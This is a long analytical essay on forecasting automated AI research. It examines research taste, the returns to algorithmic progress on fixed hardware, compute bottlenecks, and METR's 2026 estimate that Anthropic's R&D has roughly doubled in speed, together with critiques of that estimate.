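The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts numbers on taste in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its model first predicts when an AI will replace a laboratory's entire coding staff, and then when an AI will match the best human researcher's taste. At that point it assumes that AI can do all the research. In simplified form,

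$$\text{research effort} = \text{taste} \times \text{experiment throughput}$$

Automating coding lets a laboratory run more experiments, but this helps less and less as the laboratory runs short of compute. Better research taste continues to help because it makes each experiment more valuable.

In the model, the best researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. They are three standard deviations above the median, and each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.5. If this pattern continued beyond the human range, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. A survey of 12 people roughly supports the pattern among human researchers, but nobody knows whether it continues that far. The full model reduces the gains as AI approaches an assumed upper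 limit on research taste.

In the model, a laboratory's taste is the average across its researchers, and AI systems replace researchers as they surpass them. An average probably understates the influence of the best researchers, who set the direction for everyone else. If they already make most of the important choices, copying them would raise a real laboratory's output by less than the model predicts.

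The model can also show whether taste alone would keep accelerating progress after full automation. This depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With median settings, it does not, so each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At the median, five doublings would take nearly four years. If each took 70% as long as the previous one, as in the group's earlier AI 2027 forecast, five would take less than a year and a half. Fewer than a fifth of the new simulations are at least that fast. These figures assume that chips and coding ability stay fixed, whereas the full forecast lets both improve.

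The 38% depends heavily on judgement. The forecasters had no long record of AI research taste to extrapolate, so they looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. They acknowledge that only some of the model's settings have empirical support. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier stage of the forecast for relying too much on time horizons. METR could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049 by changing one assumption about how horizons grow. METR's own model avoids some of this sensitivity but doesn't separate taste from engineering, so it is little help in predicting what happens after AI matches the best researchers.

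### Whether compute makes the star researcher

A sceptic could argue that the best researchers look exceptional partly because laboratories give them more compute. Suppose 100 researchers each run ten experiments, and each experiment has a 2% chance of success. On average, 18 researchers will have at least one success through luck alone. If the laboratory then gives those 18 half of the next year's 1,000 experiments, each of them will on average produce four to five times as many advances as a colleague who had no early success, despite having no better judgement.

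In practice, laboratories give more compute to researchers with stronger reputations, and Noam Shazeer's reported dispute over chips shows how much a leading researcher can care about his allocation. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of skill from the effect of compute. Trials with random compute budgets, like those Ho and Whitfill propose, could do so if the organisers also recorded who chose each experiment.

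Researchers tend to describe judgement as the scarce skill. In an interview quoted in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says that many people have long lists of ideas, and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue with imperfect information. If Douglas is right, a researcher who is good at guessing which ideas will work saves the laboratory many expensive failures.

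Having more compute may also improve a researcher's judgement. *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, which suggests that people who see the results of more experiments should develop better taste. Early luck would then bring more compute, and more compute would bring better judgement, so both sides could be partly right. An AI could pass on what it learned to all its copies, which people can't do. But *Research is exploration* suggests that taste may lose value as the frontier moves, so AI researchers might have to keep running experiments to maintain it.

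The objection reduces the expected gain from copying the best researchers, but probably doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the best researcher in the hypothetical laboratory had a true success rate of 3%, and extra compute explained the rest of the apparent advantage. Using that researcher's judgement everywhere would then produce 30 advances a year instead of 60, which is still 50% more than the original 20. An AI with better judgement than any human could also help, whether or not today's top researchers are as good as their reputations suggest.

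### Testing AI's research judgement

Most tests of AI research ability focus on engineering, because a program can check whether code works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exception, a 2025 test by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems had to predict which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks. In some cases they were more accurate than human experts. A laboratory needs a similar ability to decide which experiment to run, though choosing between two given ideas is easier than coming up with a good one.

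A newer test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), gave much less encouraging results. It measured whether models share experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident in both scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

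Other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest among the models, at 60%, and the other 18 were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Even the 60% may be partly luck, because with only 92 pairs and 19 models, the best score would probably be near 60% if all the models were guessing. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more compute for reasoning, which suggests some real ability.

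Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals had the same question.

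The human results also give reason to be cautious about the idea of taste. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that the team selected because one researcher had a strong preference. The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed, so a model with better judgement than the experts could score poorly. It covers safety research, where success is often hard to define, and may not show how well models can choose experiments to improve training efficiency.

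*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested complete pieces of research instead of proposals. AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and did the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. One would expect this if AI currently supplies plenty of competent labour but much less of the judgement about which experiments are worth running. But the study covers only two cases, and researchers may judge work harshly when it answers their own question differently.

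## When the feedback loop sustains itself on fixed hardware

If AI systems gained the research judgement that most now lack and could do all of AI research, progress would jump, but it would not necessarily keep speeding up. Better algorithms would make these systems more productive researchers, but each further improvement would be harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, whether progress kept speeding up would depend on which effect was stronger.

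### When AI does all the research

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort, then in suitable units

$$\text{growth of } A = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

As before, λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half as much growth once algorithms are four times as efficient. The ratio of the exponents gives the returns to research:

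$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

This is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

With human researchers, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does all the research and its effort grows in step with *A*, then

$$\text{growth of } A \propto A^{\lambda}A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate therefore rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* equals 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows.

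Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

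Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. In another of their examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in the first ten months.

The common objection that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field does not rule out acceleration, because the model already includes this effect by setting β above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite Nicholas Bloom and others (2020), who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need more and more research to sustain steady progress. For semiconductors, Davidson has estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Even if these figures are somewhat too high, they put *r* far above 1 in a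 field where ideas were getting harder to find. Progress in semiconductors still did not run away, because faster chips didn't replace the engineers who designed them.

### What fixed hardware changes

The condition that *r* exceeds 1 assumes that research effort grows in step with algorithmic efficiency. But research also needs experiments. With the Cobb-Douglas form used earlier,

$$R = L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

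Better algorithms increase the amount of AI labour, *L*, but experiment compute, *E*, can't grow. Research effort therefore grows only as *A*^0.55, and

$$\text{growth of } A \propto A^{0.55\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress now accelerates only if 0.55*r* is above 1, so *r* has to exceed about 1.8. If labour's weight were 0.41, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggested, *r* would have to exceed 2.4.

Cheaper experiments would lower the threshold. Suppose more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, so that the number of experiments grows as *A*^κ. The condition becomes

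$$r > \frac{1}{0.55 + 0.45\kappa}$$

The threshold is still 1.8 if useful experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest training runs (κ = 0). It falls to 1.3 if κ is 0.5, and returns to 1 if researchers can learn as much as before from experiments at a fixed level of capability (κ = 1). The disagreement about near-frontier experiments therefore matters here as much as the value of *r*.

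The Cobb-Douglas assumption also favours a self-sustaining loop. If labour and compute are complements, extra labour can add only so much, so progress with a fixed number of experiments would eventually slow however high *r* was.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* from periods when efficiency grew at a steady rate, because *r* then equals the ratio of two growth rates:

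$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } R}$$

Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But with fixed hardware and experiments that need as much compute as before, only the very top of the range passes the threshold of 1.8.

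The estimates also come from years when compute was growing, and they measure research effort by counting researchers or their papers. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from additional compute. This makes no difference if experiment compute grew as fast as the research workforce, because total effort then grew at the same rate, but if compute grew faster, the true *r* is lower than estimated.

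At AI laboratories, compute did grow faster. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use rough figures on a natural logarithmic scale of 1.1 a year for algorithmic efficiency, 0.85 for labour and 1.3 for compute. Labour alone would give an *r* of 1.3. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the result is

$$r = \frac{1.1}{\frac{2}{3}(1.3) + \frac{1}{3}(0.85)} \approx 0.96$$

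On fixed hardware, only labour's third of the effort can keep growing, so the feedback would be about a third as strong as it needs to be. One problem with these figures is that they count a laboratory's staff and chips but not the outside research it uses. Ho and Whitfill also consider the data behind the whole debate less reliable than most people realise.

### The case for returns above 1

Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimate of *r* for image recognition, which is 1.4 with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These numbers mostly cover efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to allow for new capabilities and post-training, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower that to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware.

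Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out a similar calculation step by step.

| Adjustment | *r* after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware with new easy gains | 1.7 |
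| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Their final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1. Their *r* already includes labour's weight, so the threshold for their estimate is 1. Comparing the estimate with 1.8 would count the hardware limit twice.

Davidson and Houlden's reduction of *r* for experiment compute looks small. They give labour and compute equal weight, so if compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, removing that growth should have halved *r*, but they cut it by only a quarter. They reply that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run has not grown. The next reduction, from 3 to 1.7, is larger, but its only evidence is the difference between Hernandez and Brown's doubling time for image classifiers and Erdil and Besiroglu's shorter one.

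Most of the case for an *r* above 1 comes from the upward adjustment for capability. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. In an appendix, they leave capability out and count only how efficiently the AI runs, which gives an *r* of about 1 to 2. They don't apply the two reductions for fixed hardware to this version, but reductions in the same proportions as in the table would lower *r* to between 0.4 and 0.8. Anyone who doubts that small gains in capability are worth so many extra researchers should therefore expect progress to fizzle out.

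### How long an acceleration could last

Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen after a company replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They draw the speed of software progress just after this change from a range of 2 to 32 times the recent rate, with a median of 8. Their production function gives 15, by multiplying a factor of 2.8 for the number of researchers by 5.5 for their speed. They chose a lower median to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made many of the easier improvements.

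They also need to know how much room for improvement there is. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. This suggests that efficiency could improve about 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. They add gains from better data and from learning methods that evolution couldn't find, for a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. They describe this number as a massive remaining uncertainty.

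In the simulations, software alone has about a 60% chance of producing at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of producing at least ten. A year of progress means the amount that software and compute together have recently produced in a year. Because Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements at the recent rate.

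The 60% includes cases where progress speeds up once and then holds steady, so it is not the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, it would produce four years of total progress in a year. The equations give a similar result when every setting is at its median. Software at first doubles every 11 days, compared with every three months before. The pace rises by 17% over the first eight doublings, then falls as improvements run out. The year produces about 26 doublings, or a little over three years of total progress.

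In this median case, the feedback loop does little more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump, which depends on what extra labour can achieve with the same experiments. Compressing ten years of progress into one would require both high returns and software that is still far from its limits.

Training time seems to matter less than one might expect. A company can't replace its AI researchers every 11 days if each training run takes three months, but it can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company uses a 30-fold gain to train models with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. When Davidson and Houlden required training to shorten in step with progress, their main results changed by only one or two percentage points. But their model can't show whether very short runs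 would work in practice.

### How strong the loop is today

The simulations begin after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI already helps research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They give an elasticity for each link in the loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI, to more research effort and back to better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself when

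$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here ε_C,A is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and ε_R,C is the effect of capability on research effort. Since the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them can stop the loop from sustaining itself. A shortage of experiment compute, research inference or human judgement would reduce ε_R,C, and a shortage of data or training compute would limit capability.

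To put numbers on the formula, the team assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so *r* is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition is then

$$1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5 > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad \varepsilon_{R,C} > 0.15$$

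For the feedback loop to sustain itself on fixed hardware, one extra ECI point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

For comparison, they look at the period since Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that time, studies did not conclusively show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed about a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that it made them about four times as productive. That gives

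$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9% per point. The loop's strength is then 0.56, a little over half of what it needs to be. Research would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points, not four times.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and point out that it describes people's own tasks, which are only part of research. If labour has a weight of 0.55, making it four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 2.1, or about 5% per point. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the loop would be about four to seven times too weak to sustain itself, even before allowing for experiments.

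Another reason for scepticism is that the benefit of more capable AI researchers depends on how much of the research effort they provide. The team estimates that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If the figure is 30%, research inference would have to make up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and if it is 15%, even 100% would fall just short. There are no public data on the actual share, and the 15% to 30% range comes from work published in 2023, before reasoning models, so this calculation is a weak basis for a forecast.

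The loop could also be stronger than the main calculation suggests, because its strength depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers disagree about. The table varies only that rate and holds the 9% fixed.

| Annual gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pre-training at small scale | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5× | Pre-training at the frontier | 0.83 | 0.47 |
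| 3× | Main calculation | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 10× | All software progress | 2.10 | 1.18 |

If Ho's best guess of tenfold annual progress is right, the loop has already passed the threshold. Outsiders can't rule this out from benchmark scores. A rise of 14 ECI points a year implies that effective compute grows 8.6-fold over the same period. Algorithms contribute a factor of only 1.7 if training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, but nearly all of the growth if training compute has hardly increased. Developers have mostly stopped publishing the training compute figures that would settle the question.

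The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests AI labour is becoming more important, but it also means research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower *r*. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet but could soon become so. That seems fair, although their evidence is too weak to establish either claim.

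### Temporary and narrow accelerations

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration, because the elasticities can change. Suppose half of a training run's compute goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. If AI cuts the compute needed for the first half by a factor of 100, the whole run still takes 50.5% of the original compute, so efficiency has only about doubled. Progress could be very fast at first and then almost stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster.

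AI agents showed a small version of this on the NanoGPT speedrun, where they soon lost their cost advantage over people. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples, since agents quickly take the fruit within reach. The comparison fits current agents but may not fit better ones, which could find improvements that current agents can't.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient but improve more slowly at tasks that lack a quick test of success. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, while AI's usefulness in the wider economy would grow much more slowly.

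### Loops that add more chips

Hardware can also grow, and better AI can help it grow. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to build a still more capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues include this loop, its strength counts towards the threshold, so AI research could sustain an acceleration even if the algorithmic loop were too weak to do so alone. The revenue loop already operates inside individual companies, though investors still fund much of their spending.

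For the field as a whole, someone has to make the additional chips. If AI does all the research but *r* is below the threshold of 1.8, steady growth in chips leads in the long run to steady algorithmic progress at the rate

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{0.45\,r}{1-0.55\,r} \times \text{growth of } E$$

The table shows the resulting yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Its columns use Dwarkesh's estimates that compute grows 3× a year now and will grow 1.7× a year once AI companies can't take over any more chip production.

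| *r* | Compute grows 1.7× a year | Compute grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.7× | 3× |
| 1.2 | 2.3× | 5.7× |
| 1.5 | 7.7× | 69× |

Below the threshold, the growth of the chip supply determines the rate of progress, even with no human researchers left. Automation multiplies the effect of each new chip, and the multiplier becomes very large as *r* approaches 1.8.

AI could also speed up growth in the chip supply by designing better chips and running factories more efficiently. The high returns to chip research are a reason to expect large gains. However, Chan and colleagues note that a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. If AI fit two years of that improvement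 into one, computing power per dollar would grow 2.25-fold a year. That would be a large change for the chip industry but slow compared with software that doubles every few weeks.

Money is a further limit. Genewein's team estimates that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Five more years at that rate would multiply it almost 100-fold. Chan and colleagues say AI companies already spend a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Spending could therefore keep growing at this rate only if AI also made the whole economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that AI won't do this among the best arguments against acceleration.

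Local opposition slows construction too. Cunningham's team cites reports that it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Automated researchers could do little about this opposition, even with much better algorithms.

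## How much research has sped up so far, and what share compute explains

Estimates of how much AI already speeds up its own development have relied on public benchmark scores and surveys of laboratory staff. In November 2026, METR published the first outside measurement of how much research has sped up inside a frontier laboratory. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because its researchers use AI.

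If that is right, compute can't have been an absolute limit on what better research labour could add. But Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout, so some of the gain may have come from running more experiments.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not test the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they never asked to.

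Scores for unreleased models matter because a laboratory can use a model in its research long before customers see it. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

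METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, so readers know that more evidence exists but can't judge it. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

### How fast the benchmark scores have risen

The main public evidence of a speedup is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

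If the earlier rate was equivalent to effective compute growing 8.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's index implies for the whole field, the new rate, 1.9 times as fast, is equivalent to about 60-fold growth a year (8.6^1.9).

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also assumes a particular distribution of difficulty across benchmark tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference from METR's 1.9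 to the newer unreleased models.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The comparison also depends on the earlier period. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured for those years, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

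A single large jump can also look like a change in the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one large jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend, because their scores kept rising at the faster pace.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that progress was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Progress on open-ended work, including choosing which experiments to run, could be much slower than on these tasks.

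### METR's explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That makes the change in research larger than the headline figure suggests. Suppose that training compute and better software each supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume. If compute's half continued at the old pace, software progress would have to triple for total progress to double:

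$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 2$$

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff could not agree on a figure, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the possible causes.

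The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

Two other statements in Anthropic's documents suggest that the company had nearly doubled its research speed before METR finished its work. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of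 catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is the most direct evidence so far against the view that a shortage of experiment compute is about to limit automated research. But METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the result. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

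### Tadepalli's reply

A laboratory may see no bottleneck in experiment compute because it keeps buying more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credits AI with gains that came partly from those purchases. METR ruled out faster growth of training compute, but not of experiment compute.

Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas form with Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour (*L*) and 0.45 for experiment compute (*E*). Suppose AI makes every researcher three times as productive, so *L* triples. One more chip for experiments then adds 3^0.55, or 1.8, times as much progress as before, because there are more good ideas waiting for it. If chips cost the same as before and progress is worth as much to the company, it should keep buying until *E* has tripled as well. More generally, if AI multiplies labour by *K*, the total gain is

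$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct effect on researchers accounts for 55% of this gain and the additional compute for 45%. METR's 80% therefore divides into 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% left for hiring and everything else. For a doubling of progress, these shares correspond to factors of 1.36 for AI's direct effect, 1.28 for extra experiment compute, and 1.15 for the other causes. Without additional chips, AI would have made research about a third faster.

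The conclusion that compute should grow in proportion to labour doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas form, but the shares credited to AI and compute depend on the exponents, which nobody has measured. If labour's weight were 0.41, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests, AI's share would fall to 33% and compute's would rise to 47%.

#### The price of more chips

The weakest assumption is that Anthropic can add experiment compute at a constant cost. Capacity it can use immediately costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts, and any chips it diverts from serving customers stop earning revenue.

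The table shows the formula's results if AI doubles researchers' productivity and each doubling of experiment compute raises the cost of the next chip by a given factor. The last column is AI's share of the combined gain from AI and compute.

| Rise in the cost of a chip when compute doubles | Increase in experiment compute | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0× | 55% |
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 72% |
| 2× | 1.3× | 78% |
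| 2.5× | 1.2× | 81% |
| No more chips at any price | none | 100% |

AI's direct effect could therefore account for METR's full 80% if costs rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling and compute explained all of the remaining 20%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that Tadepalli's post reaches the same figure. That rise seems too large for a company with a year to plan, but a smaller one is likely, and even a 1.5-fold rise would move most of the credit back to AI. If labour and compute are complements, the laboratory has a stronger reason to buy chips despite the cost, and more of the credit stays with compute.

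#### How quickly Anthropic moved its compute

Tadepalli also assumes that Anthropic adjusted quickly. According to the summary, AI would deserve credit for the full 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a lab that constantly thinks about how to allocate its chips.

The fall in customers' share of Anthropic's compute, from 44% to at most 27% in the year to the first half of 2026, gives a rough check. The share left for everything else rose from 56% to at least 73%, or by a factor of 1.3. If total compute stayed on its earlier trend and experiments got their part of the increase, the extra experiments would have sped up software progress by

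$$1.3^{0.45} \approx 1.13$$

That explains about 17% of a doubling, roughly half of the 36% that Tadepalli attributes to compute. The check could easily be wrong in either direction, because the figures end in June, before the newest unreleased models finished training, and don't separate experiments from other internal uses. They do confirm that the company moved a substantial part of its compute within a year.

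The interviews offer some support for Tadepalli too. The same summary quotes a researcher who told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". One would expect to hear this if AI had made code easy to produce and experiments relatively scarce. But one researcher's complaint doesn't contradict METR's finding for the company as a whole, because a team can be short of compute while the company's total grows fast enough to sustain progress.

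#### Who should get the credit

METR's 80% could be correct even if Tadepalli is right about how much compute Anthropic added. If Anthropic had never been able to use AI in its research, it would have gone without AI's direct help and had less reason to buy the extra chips. Both differences count as effects of AI, so the full 80% is attributed to AI.

If Anthropic had had the same AI systems but had been unable to expand its experiments beyond the earlier trend, it would have kept only the direct effect, or 44% of the acceleration. METR estimated what caused the speed-up, whereas Tadepalli estimated how much of it a limit on chips would have prevented. Tadepalli's figure is more useful for the argument about automated research on fixed hardware, though the evidence on chip costs and reallocation suggests that his estimate for compute is somewhat high. He infers that the result favours AI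 regulations that restrict compute for research and development.

### How staff can feel 12 times as productive

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, a 12-fold gain seems impossible to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast.

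Part of the explanation is that the polls are poor evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the results very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. People also judge their own speed badly. In METR's early 2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with AI tools, so the error at Anthropic is probably smaller.

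It also isn't clear what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain: the company would have to be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. Someone who clicks an emoji is more likely to recall a task that took an hour instead of a day, often one that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

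#### From code to research

Research involves much more than code. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out in July 2026 what a large increase in code would do for a researcher's total output. The note gives his own opinion, and he says that others at METR disagree. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives

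$$\text{uplift} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

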